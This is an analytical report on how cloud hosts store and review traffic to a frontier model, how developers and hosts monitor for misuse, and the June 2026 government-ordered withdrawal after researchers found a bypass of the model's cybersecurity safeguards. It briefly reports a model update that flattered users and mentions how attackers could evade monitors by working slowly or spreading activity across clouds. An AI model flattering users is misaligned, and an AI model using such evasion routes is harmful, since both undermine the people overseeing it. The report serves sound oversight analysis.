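When Claude Fable 5 launched on Amazon Bedrock, customers agreed to share their data with Anthropic by choosing the `provider_data_share` setting. Anthropic required 30-day storage and human review of the data, and AWS warned customers that it would leave AWS's "data and security boundary". Anthropic withdrew the model three days later because of a US government order, but the requirement still applied when it returned. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod got the model working with that setting on July 5, as it described in *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*.

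AWS formally changed the arrangement between August 20 and September 1. The last Service Terms that ConductAtlas recorded with the data-sharing clause are dated August 20. At about the same time, in its launch post for Fable 5.1, AWS asked customers to choose a new setting, aws_review, under which AWS stores and reviews the traffic itself. Classmethod tried Fable 5.1 on September 2 and reported in *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that the model's documentation already required the new setting. AWS most likely timed the switch to the launch of Fable 5.1.

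How much traffic reached Anthropic before then is harder to establish. In June, Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, noticed that AWS said the data left its boundary, while Anthropic said on its support page that retained Bedrock data stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if the records were stored in AWS and Anthropic's software and approved reviewers read them there. AWS says in its current documentation that it does not share content with developers "today", which leaves open what it did in July.

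### One request through Bedrock's settings

Bedrock's four main settings, from strictest to most permissive, are none, default, aws_review and provider_data_share. Each model has a minimum setting, and a request goes through only if the customer's setting is at least that permissive. The minimum for Fable 5.2 is aws_review.

Suppose a bank has set its whole AWS account to "none", and one of its developers sends Fable 5.2 a request to check some code. The developer's project has no setting of its own. Bedrock uses the project setting if there is one, otherwise the account setting, and otherwise the model's default. Here the account's "none" applies, which is below the model's minimum, so Bedrock rejects the request with an error.

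The developer changes the project's setting to `default`, and Bedrock rejects the request again. This setting lets AWS store traffic when a model's terms require it, but does not allow human review. When the developer chooses `aws_review`, Bedrock accepts the request. AWS may then keep the prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them. The rest of the bank's account stays set to `none`.

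| The bank's setting | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | Refused | Runs; AWS stores nothing |
| default | Refused | Runs; AWS stores nothing |
| aws_review | Runs; AWS stores the traffic and may review it | Runs; AWS stores nothing |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | Same as aws_review; Anthropic receives nothing | Runs; AWS stores nothing |

If AWS and Anthropic had exempted the bank from storage, AWS would have added "none" to the settings that Fable accepts from the bank's account. The developer's first request would then have gone through, and AWS would have kept no record of it.

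The settings are easy to get wrong. Each one applies only in the AWS region where the customer set it. Bedrock also has two endpoints (addresses that software sends requests to), and project settings work on only one. Classmethod found in July that the two endpoints kept separate settings. In *Fable-5 via AWS Bedrock*, a bug report on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user who believed they had turned on data sharing still got an error saying that "default" was "not available for this model".

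These refusals are strong evidence on the operation test, at least for consent to storage. A customer cannot opt out of storage and still use Fable on Bedrock, and a company that locks the setting to "none" across all its accounts loses access to the model. A company that accepts automated checks but can't let a person read its data has no middle option. AWS publishes a sample policy for such companies, and it makes Fable unavailable.

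### The objections and Anthropic's answer

Farris argued that companies had chosen Bedrock because AWS promised that their data would never reach a model's developer, and that AWS had broken this promise. With Fable 5, Anthropic gained access to customers' prompts and the model's answers. Companies therefore had to revise their data-processing contracts and reconsider their legal basis for every task they gave the model.

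He was just as critical of how AWS introduced the change. The setting went live with the model, without warning to security teams, and one command could change it for a whole account. The guidance on blocking it came later. Many companies' monitoring tools would also have missed a change to the setting, because one of the two endpoints logged it separately from the rest of Bedrock.

Customers in regulated industries had more specific problems. A German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the storage rule a "deal breaker". Someone who handled health data asked whether they now needed a separate agreement with Anthropic. US law requires one with any company that handles patient records, and theirs was with AWS. Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*), although it was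 selling the model to customers through Foundry.

The switch in late August resolved the main objection on Bedrock, because AWS now does the review and Anthropic doesn't receive the data, but it did not resolve every objection. Farris had worried that US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to demand data from Anthropic, and the same law applies to AWS, which is also an American company. He had also complained that AWS did not explain how it would tell customers when a model's storage rules changed. Less than three months later the rules changed again, in customers' favour.

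Anthropic's own answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced at the start of September. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company denied that its reason for introducing storage was to train models on business data. It said that customers generally understood the reason for the storage rule, but that many in regulated industries found it hard to use a model with such a rule. It had worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative.

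Under this programme, customers can keep the stored traffic in their own cloud account, protected by their encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login credentials. Warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the traffic. Anthropic planned to introduce the programme in phases from autumn 2026, with equivalent controls on all three large clouds.

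Warning the customer is a reasonable defence against an outsider who steals a bank's credentials, or against a rogue employee, because the bank wants to catch both. It is much weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, since the warning then goes to the suspect. Anthropic reduces that risk by choosing which customers are eligible. Help Net Security observed that Anthropic has not said how long the rolling window is, so it is hard to judge how much an attacker could hide by working slowly.

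Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention while they wait for the new system, but everyone else is still subject to the 30-day rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the announcement as a reversal, which is true only for the eligible customers. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until December 31, 2026, according to AWS, and is meant for customers' internal use.

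The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for storage. Anthropic says that detecting sophisticated misuse requires stored traffic, and that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Yet it has let some business customers use the model for months with no traffic stored. The live filter and the usage policy still apply to them, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption from anyone who misuses it. I think the decision is defensible as a temporary measure for well-known companies with their own security teams. But the storage rule has not applied everywhere the model is offered, and Anthropic relaxed it under commercial pressure.

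### When the host does the review

For customers without an exemption, AWS now does the monitoring that Anthropic gave as its reason for the 30-day rule. Automated systems search all stored Fable traffic, and AWS staff may read what a classifier has flagged. This counts as coverage under the operation test, which requires only that a safeguard runs, regardless of which company runs it. AWS may be better placed than Anthropic to do some of this monitoring, because it knows who pays for the account and can see whether someone has just used the same credentials from an unfamiliar place.

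Human review is less certain than the setting's name suggests. AWS says Anthropic requires it as a condition of access to the model, but describes flagged traffic only as "subject to potential human review", so AWS could read very little of that traffic and still comply with the wording.

Host-run review also has two weaknesses that better staffing would not fix. One is that AWS sees only what happens on AWS. Anthropic wants to connect suspicious requests across sessions and accounts, and a careful attacker could spread a project over Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. AWS would see about a third of the project, while Anthropic could piece it together if it received the traffic from all three. The companies could narrow this gap by sharing warnings.

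The other weakness is that Anthropic learns less about jailbreaks. It improves its filters by studying the ones that get past them, but AWS's terms do not allow AWS to share what customers wrote. AWS could describe a new technique in general terms or test a fix itself, but either would probably be slower than showing Anthropic the prompts. The new arrangement is therefore better for privacy but worse for detecting misuse than the one customers disliked in June.

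### Fable on Google Cloud and in Foundry

On Google Cloud, the rules for Fable 5 resemble Bedrock's original ones. Google Cloud keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and tells customers that Anthropic requires them to share this data with it for abuse monitoring. Customers must also accept a safety addendum and turn on sharing separately for each location where they run the model, according to Google's set-up instructions. Google's pages on these rules name only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so its rules for later versions may differ.

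Anthropic's *API and data retention* again gives a different account, saying that retained data stays in Google's environment when Google runs the service. Farris's explanation for Bedrock could apply here too, with Anthropic reading records that Google stores. If so, review on Google Cloud is closer to what Anthropic originally wanted than review on Bedrock is. But a bank that needed to know who could read its prompts would have to ask both companies.

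Foundry is simpler because Anthropic runs Claude there and handles the data. A customer whose Azure subscription has zero data retention must create a separate subscription for Fable. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, so its investigators can look back much further than the 30 days on AWS. This arrangement gives the fullest coverage of the three, but customers must send their data to Anthropic.

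### Models with lighter rules

Claude models that Anthropic has not designated as Covered Models do not require data storage. AWS stores no data for Opus 4.8, and Claude Opus 5 on Google Cloud can run with zero data retention, according to *Claude Opus 5 is now available on Agent Platform*. Anthropic says it treats Covered Models differently because they are substantially more capable and would do more harm if misused. However, the slow attacks that justify storage do not begin at a particular level of model capability.

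OpenAI's models on Bedrock fall between the two. Except for the gpt-oss models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, keeps it for up to 30 days, and searches it automatically. This should catch best-of-N jailbreaking, since many of the hundreds of attempts would probably trigger the classifier. It is poorly suited to the espionage example, where no single request looks suspicious, so AWS might store none of them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, thus has weaker storage rules on Bedrock than Fable does.

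In Foundry, Microsoft may keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse of OpenAI's models. Customers need Microsoft's approval to avoid this, and only those with certain kinds of business agreement can apply, according to IntuitionLabs.

| Model and service | Traffic stored by default | Who reviews it | Who can grant an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS, in consultation with Anthropic |
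| Fable 5 on Google Cloud, Google managed | All, for up to 30 days | Anthropic, according to Google | Anthropic or Google |
| Fable in Foundry | All, for at least 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody | Not needed |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | AWS |
| GPT models in Foundry | Potentially all, for up to 30 days | Microsoft | Microsoft |

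### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has also tried to detect patterns of misuse without reading customers' data. On August 19, about two weeks before Anthropic announced its programme, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but the two companies soon settled on much the same design.

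According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores them on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. The prompts and answers must still be stored somewhere for these systems to search them, so "zero retention" here means that OpenAI's staff cannot read them.

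OpenAI can act on these signals, for instance by restricting an account, even if the customer would rather ignore the alert. Anthropic has described warnings that go to the customer but has not mentioned receiving a similar signal itself. OpenAI's design therefore protects better against a customer who is the source of the misuse. But OpenAI staff would have to decide whether to act without seeing the evidence, and a customer who wanted to appeal would have to show it to them.

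OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider release in September. It described the system as a feature for customers of its own interface and did not mention Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The design would need changes to work in Foundry, where Microsoft says the GPT models do not interact with any service OpenAI runs. Microsoft would have to run the detection itself, and OpenAI would receive the signals only if Microsoft passed them on.

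## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most capable models for every customer, and AWS revoked access to them on Bedrock at Anthropic's request. This is the best public evidence on the withdrawal test, because a developer had to end access to a released model on clouds it did not run. AWS posted a notice about four hours after the government's order reached Anthropic, but Google did not mention the suspension in its release notes.

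### Three days on sale

Fable 5 launched on June 9 through Anthropic's own services and on all three large clouds. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of vetted customers.

The rollout on Bedrock had barely begun. AWS offered Fable in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and was still extending access to customers' accounts on June 10. Customers also had to accept the new data-sharing terms before they could use it. Few businesses can have built anything important on the model by June 12, so withdrawing it was far less disruptive than withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for a year would have been.

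### Amazon's part

Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon sells Claude and is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

Accounts differ on how the report reached the government. According to GeekWire, The Information first reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to senior officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described Amazon calling officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, to share its findings. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gave a different account, based on two sources familiar with Amazon. In this account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem, and Jassy then mentioned it on a call with White House officials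 that had been arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) repeated this.

These accounts all rely on unnamed sources, and Amazon has not confirmed that the conversations took place. Its spokesperson told Reuters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share details of such discussions, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

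Amazon was probably not the only influence. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable launched, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

People who saw the findings disagreed about how serious they were. Officials said the bypass gave access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

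Amazon's safety framework does not require it to test other developers' models, but its researchers tested Fable 5 within days of launch and found a weakness. A host can evidently be a useful check on a developer's safeguards. However, Amazon has not published any commitment to test every model it sells, and nobody has established whether it tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request.

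### The order

A source at Anthropic told Axios that government officials called the company at 1 pm Eastern time on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. Nolan reported a different account from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The models were still available when the deadline passed.

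The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic cut off all users, including those on third-party clouds, because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Such a check would have been even harder on a third-party cloud. AWS knows which company pays for an account, but not the citizenship of every employee who types a prompt or of everyone who uses an application the company has built on Claude.

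No court has ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the powers behind it were not designed for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic objected to the process but complied.

### How quickly access ended

Customers could use Fable for more than four hours after the directive arrived. The most precise record is a log published by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's own interface. Fable answered at 9:57 pm. At 9:59 pm he got an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8 instead.

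AWS had posted its notice at 9:26 pm, half an hour before Willison lost access. The status-tracking site Pingoru kept a copy in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions, and that customers could keep using every other model. InfoQ reported that AWS also added the news to its launch post.

AWS could have posted the notice before, during or after the cut-off, though it marked the incident as "monitoring", a label companies generally use once they have acted and are watching the result. Nobody seems to have published a log for Bedrock like Willison's. Still, Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, and nothing suggests that Bedrock customers kept it much longer than Anthropic's direct customers did.

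It is also unclear how much of the four hours AWS needed, because neither company has disclosed when Anthropic made its request. Anthropic spent part of the evening arguing with officials, so AWS may have taken hours to act on a request made at six o'clock, or minutes to act on one made at nine. The case therefore gives only a rough upper limit of half a day for a host's response.

The evidence for Microsoft is indirect. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable across all products of Copilot, its coding assistant, on June 12 and left the other Claude models running. It reported this in a note of the same date, added to its announcement of Fable's launch in Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft had advertised Fable in Foundry as powering agents in Copilot, so Foundry customers probably lost the model at about the same time. Anthropic itself runs Claude in Foundry, so it should have been able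 to turn the model off there without asking Microsoft.

Google runs the Google-managed version of Claude, so it would have had to act on Anthropic's request, as AWS did. Google Cloud recorded the launch in its release notes on June 9, but not the suspension or the return. The best evidence that Google cut access is Anthropic's promise on June 30 to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry". Fable must therefore have been off on all three, but there is no public record of when Google acted or what its customers saw.

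### How access came back

The government relaxed the order in stages, beginning with Mythos 5, the more dangerous model. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore access for roughly 100 US organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Partial access was practical because Anthropic could check a short list of approved organisations, but not all of Fable's users.

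Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic announced that it would restore Fable to its own services the next day and to the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

Bedrock was only partly ready on July 1. The consultancy Classmethod tested it at 2:50 am Eastern time, as it described in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS now listed Fable as active in five regions, including Ohio, Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm. The results depended on how Classmethod sent its requests:

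- Requests that AWS routed only among its US regions worked.
- Requests through the global route failed. From Virginia they produced an unexplained server error. From Tokyo the error concerned data retention, perhaps because Classmethod had not turned on data sharing in that region.
- Requests to the newer of Bedrock's two endpoints failed in all five regions, with a message that the model did not exist.

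Some Bedrock customers thus had Fable back within hours of Anthropic's own customers, if not sooner, while others on the same cloud had to wait. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that customers on all three clouds regained access soon after July 1, but it gives no dates for the individual clouds.

| Service | When access ended on June 12 | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
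| Anthropic's own interface | 9:59 pm, in one user's log | July 1 |
| Claude on Bedrock | Time not recorded; AWS posted its notice at 9:26 pm | July 1 for some routes |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Not recorded | Soon after July 1 |
| Claude in Foundry | Not recorded; GitHub Copilot lost the model that day | Soon after July 1 |

Fable 5 came back with an additional filter, which Anthropic had trained with the government's involvement. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic described the filter as part of Fable 5 and did not discuss the clouds separately. Classmethod only asked the model to confirm its name, so its test does not show whether the new filter was running on Bedrock that morning.

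The episode also does not show how long a host takes to install an urgent fix, because AWS and Google had time to prepare during the 19 days the model was offline.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most serious bypasses as soon as it had confirmed their severity. The proposal does not specify when a host should stop serving a model.

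### Why the hosts had little reason to refuse

AWS's notice confirms that Anthropic asked it to end access and that it did, and that a host can end access for all its customers on the same day. That is enough for Fable to pass the withdrawal test on Bedrock in June 2026. But AWS did not mention any contractual duty to comply, and it had several other reasons for complying.

The directive was the most important factor. Lutnick addressed it to Anthropic, but AWS is an American company and would have taken a considerable legal risk by continuing to serve the models to foreigners. Amazon had also reportedly warned the government about Fable the day before, so it could hardly have argued that the model should stay on sale. A request that Anthropic made only on its own judgement would not have had the same force, and this case doesn't show how a host would respond to one.

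The hosts also lost little business, because they could still sell other Claude models. AWS told customers that they could keep using Opus 4.8 "in full confidence". Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on June 29, while Fable was still offline (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026). Google Cloud added the new Claude Sonnet 5 the next day.

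A harder test would be withdrawing a model that had been on sale for a year and that hospitals or banks used daily, with no adequate replacement. The host would have promised those customers a service and might ask the developer for months of notice. Google sets separate retirement dates for the Claude models it runs. Those dates are for routine retirements, but they show that a host can have its own view of when to retire a model.

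The withdrawal also covered only access to the models. Anthropic asked AWS to stop customers from using them, and neither company mentioned deleting the weights. AWS was serving Fable again within hours of the date Anthropic had announced, and in more regions than before, so it probably either kept its copies of the weights or received new ones before the relaunch. If AWS kept them, the models stayed offline for those 19 days partly because AWS chose not to restore them.

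## Whether a developer would withdraw a hosted model by its own choice

The June 2026 shutdown is evidence that Anthropic can end access to its models on other companies' clouds, but not that it would choose to, because the shutdown followed a government order. Neither Anthropic's current scaling policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to withdraw a released model for safety reasons. Selling through hosts probably makes a voluntary withdrawal more expensive, but by less than the size of the deals between developers and hosts suggests.

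### What the frameworks promise

The clearest promise was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. If a model turned out to need ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide at once, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers, sending certain subjects to a less capable model or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. If those could not reduce the risk enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold.

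Anthropic expected to need this last step rarely, and it promised to choose the adequate interim measure that changed customers' experience least. That preference suits a service Anthropic runs itself, but on Bedrock, AWS would have to install the new filter or adjust the monitoring. If that took a week, turning the model off there might be the only quick way to reduce the risk. Anthropic could then withdraw the model from one cloud and leave it on sale elsewhere, an option that version 2.2 neither mentioned nor ruled out.

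Version 3.4 has no step for withdrawing a model. In Appendix A, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. If a competitor merely adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

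If a Claude model on Bedrock proved more dangerous than Anthropic had thought, while Anthropic's competitors were about level with it and no more careful, neither commitment to delay would apply. For cases like this, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". It added wording to that effect in April 2026, but the wording doesn't commit it to any particular decision.

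The policy has one relevant check. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. But these reports come out every three to six months, which is too slow for an emergency.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter before release than after it. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not commit to restricting the model if the review finds them insufficient. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a separate process for investigating and mitigating critical safety incidents, which could also lead to a withdrawal.

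OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

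### What hosts add to the cost

Anthropic depends heavily on its hosts for sales. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the registration statement for selling shares to the public. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That figure does not separate services that hosts run, such as Bedrock, from those that Anthropic runs and a host only bills for.

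The hosts take a fairly small cut of sales through their clouds. Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account of Reuters' reporting on a confidential draft of the prospectus. Anthropic warned in the draft that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing capacity. Hosts can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how much capacity they give it and how hard they promote its models. Amazon and Google were also responsible for collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025.

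A host that objected to a withdrawal would therefore have several ways to retaliate against Anthropic. However, companies write risk warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and these warnings are not evidence that a host has ever used its leverage.

Notice periods and service guarantees are probably a smaller obstacle to withdrawal. Hosts schedule ordinary retirements in advance, and Google sets its own dates for the Claude models it runs, so an abrupt withdrawal would disrupt customers who had planned around those dates. But Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock without a warranty, so customers have a weak legal claim against it, and hosts that guarantee uptime usually compensate customers with credits on later bills.

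Losing customers is a bigger danger. 龙 reported that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that most of its large customers have no long-term contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted these customers' freedom to leave with Anthropic's fixed obligations, which would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

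*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing capacity, even if it leaves some unused. A week earlier, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) put the total at $269 billion or more. Payments are due as the hosts deliver the capacity, and the Amazon agreement runs until April 2036.

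At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, $276 billion is about four years' revenue. Zinner (2026) calculated in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that computing and infrastructure cost the company 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If those costs stayed fixed and a withdrawal halved revenue, sales would no longer cover them.

A withdrawal would be easier than it looks from these figures. Anthropic would need a great deal of computing capacity even if it sold every model directly, so most of this bill is not a cost of selling through hosts. It could also use the capacity freed by a withdrawal to train new models or run older ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Losing all its revenue for a month would therefore cost Anthropic about $5.6 billion, or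 4 per cent of the money it has on hand.

### Hosts as shareholders

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its holding in the first quarter of 2026, and that outsiders estimate that it owns a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic. All the hosts together earned about $1.25 billion from distributing Claude in the first half of the year, if the 2025 fee rate still applied. Amazon therefore has much more at stake as an investor than as a distributor. A withdrawal that drove customers away would reduce the value of its shares, but a catastrophe involving Claude would probably reduce it far more.

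PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, described Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest sources of revenue. If either reduced its commitment, Anthropic would lose both investment and revenue. But the two companies probably could not vote to stop a withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are "primarily strategic business partners", a description that fits Amazon and Google.

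The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of the people it affects. The directors could cite that duty to defend an expensive withdrawal, but it does not require them to order one.

### A hypothetical withdrawal

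In this hypothetical example, only the 16 per cent fee comes from reported figures. Two developers each earn $100 million a month from their best model. One sells only directly, and the other makes half its sales through hosts. Both withdraw the model for a month and offer an older one at the same price.

Suppose that during that month 30 per cent of direct sales and 50 per cent of sales through hosts go to a rival. The share is higher for sales through hosts because those customers can already reach rival models from the same cloud account.

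| | Sells only directly | Sells half through hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales lost | $30 million | $15 million |
| Sales through hosts lost | None | $25 million |
| Host fees saved | None | $4 million |
| Net loss for the month | $30 million | $36 million |

The developer with hosts loses 20 per cent more than the direct seller. If half of the lost business never returned, the losses over a year would reach $234 million for the developer with hosts and $195 million for the direct seller. For both, losing that business permanently would cost far more than the month offline.

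The result depends on how readily hosted customers switch to rivals. If they were no more likely to leave than direct customers, the developer with hosts would lose $27.6 million in the month, less than the direct seller, because it would save on fees. The two would lose the same amount if about 36 per cent of hosted sales went to rivals. The share may well be higher, since Bedrock offers both Claude and GPT models, but customers who switched would still have to adapt and retest their software. The example also leaves out retaliation by the host.

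### Whether partners make a pause less credible

Several commentators doubt that developers would stop if stopping were expensive. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article from June 2026, argues that nothing can currently make a developer keep to a pause, including its scaling policy, its customers and the partners who finance its computing. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found no clear account of how Anthropic would ever decide to stop scaling up its models. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow frontier development on its own.

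These critics are mainly concerned with pauses in building new models. Withdrawing a released model is easier in some ways, since the developer can do it in a day and reverse it later, but it takes away something customers are already paying for. One test in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, whether the company is following a rule it accepted in advance, is also useful here. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained such a rule for withdrawals, whereas version 3.4 leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

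A developer could make a withdrawal more credible by reserving the right to suspend a model in its contract with the host. The right would not make up for the lost sales, but the host would know the risk when it signed and could not treat a suspension as a breach. Anthropic already has a flexible contract with one supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that it rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a deal that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. But Anthropic is the customer in that deal, and ninety days would be too long to wait in a safety emergency. It is not public whether Anthropic's agreement with AWS lets it suspend a model immediately.

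The argument that hosts will support a withdrawal because they share the liability is less convincing. Under California's SB 53, a developer could owe a penalty for a missing safeguard while the host owed nothing. The host could still face lawsuits and lose its customers' trust after a disaster, and some hosts would also lose money on their shares. Amazon reportedly warned officials about Fable 5 while selling it, so a host will not always resist a withdrawal.

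The best reply to the sceptics is that customers can fall back on an older model. Fable's filter already sends some requests to Opus 4.8, so many customers' systems have handled answers from the older model. Version 2.2 listed this kind of rerouting among its interim measures. If an older model kept 90 per cent of sales in both channels, the direct seller in the hypothetical example would lose $10 million in the month and the developer with hosts would lose $9.2 million. So a good fallback matters more than how the developer sells its models. It would not help if the older model had the same weakness, and it would keep fewer customers if rivals' newest models were much better.

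A developer also has a reason not to withdraw a model when the same cloud offers competing models. If Anthropic removed Fable from Bedrock while GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, an attacker might switch models, and the withdrawal would cost Anthropic money without making anyone much safer. Anthropic made a similar point in June, when it told officials in a reply that weaker models could do the same things as Fable. This argument is sometimes correct, but every developer on the same cloud can make it at the same time.

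Joint action would weaken that excuse. In its policy proposals, OpenAI calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and government intervention to keep safety measures adequate as models become more capable. A host that sells several developers' models could help by agreeing in advance to suspend every model with the same serious weakness.

### What developers have done without an order

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is good evidence that a developer will accept some losses for safety without being ordered to. But no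 paying customer lost access to a model, and OpenAI did not need a host's cooperation.

In April 2025, OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the update had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI restored the previous version, so users still had a working product, and it ran the service itself.

On June 12, shortly before the formal order, Anthropic may have had to decide whether to withdraw a hosted model. If the White House adviser David Sacks's disputed account is right, Anthropic declined a request to fix or withdraw Fable when it believed that officials were exaggerating the danger. It might act differently if its own staff found something worse, but it would still be judging how serious the problem was while standing to lose sales.

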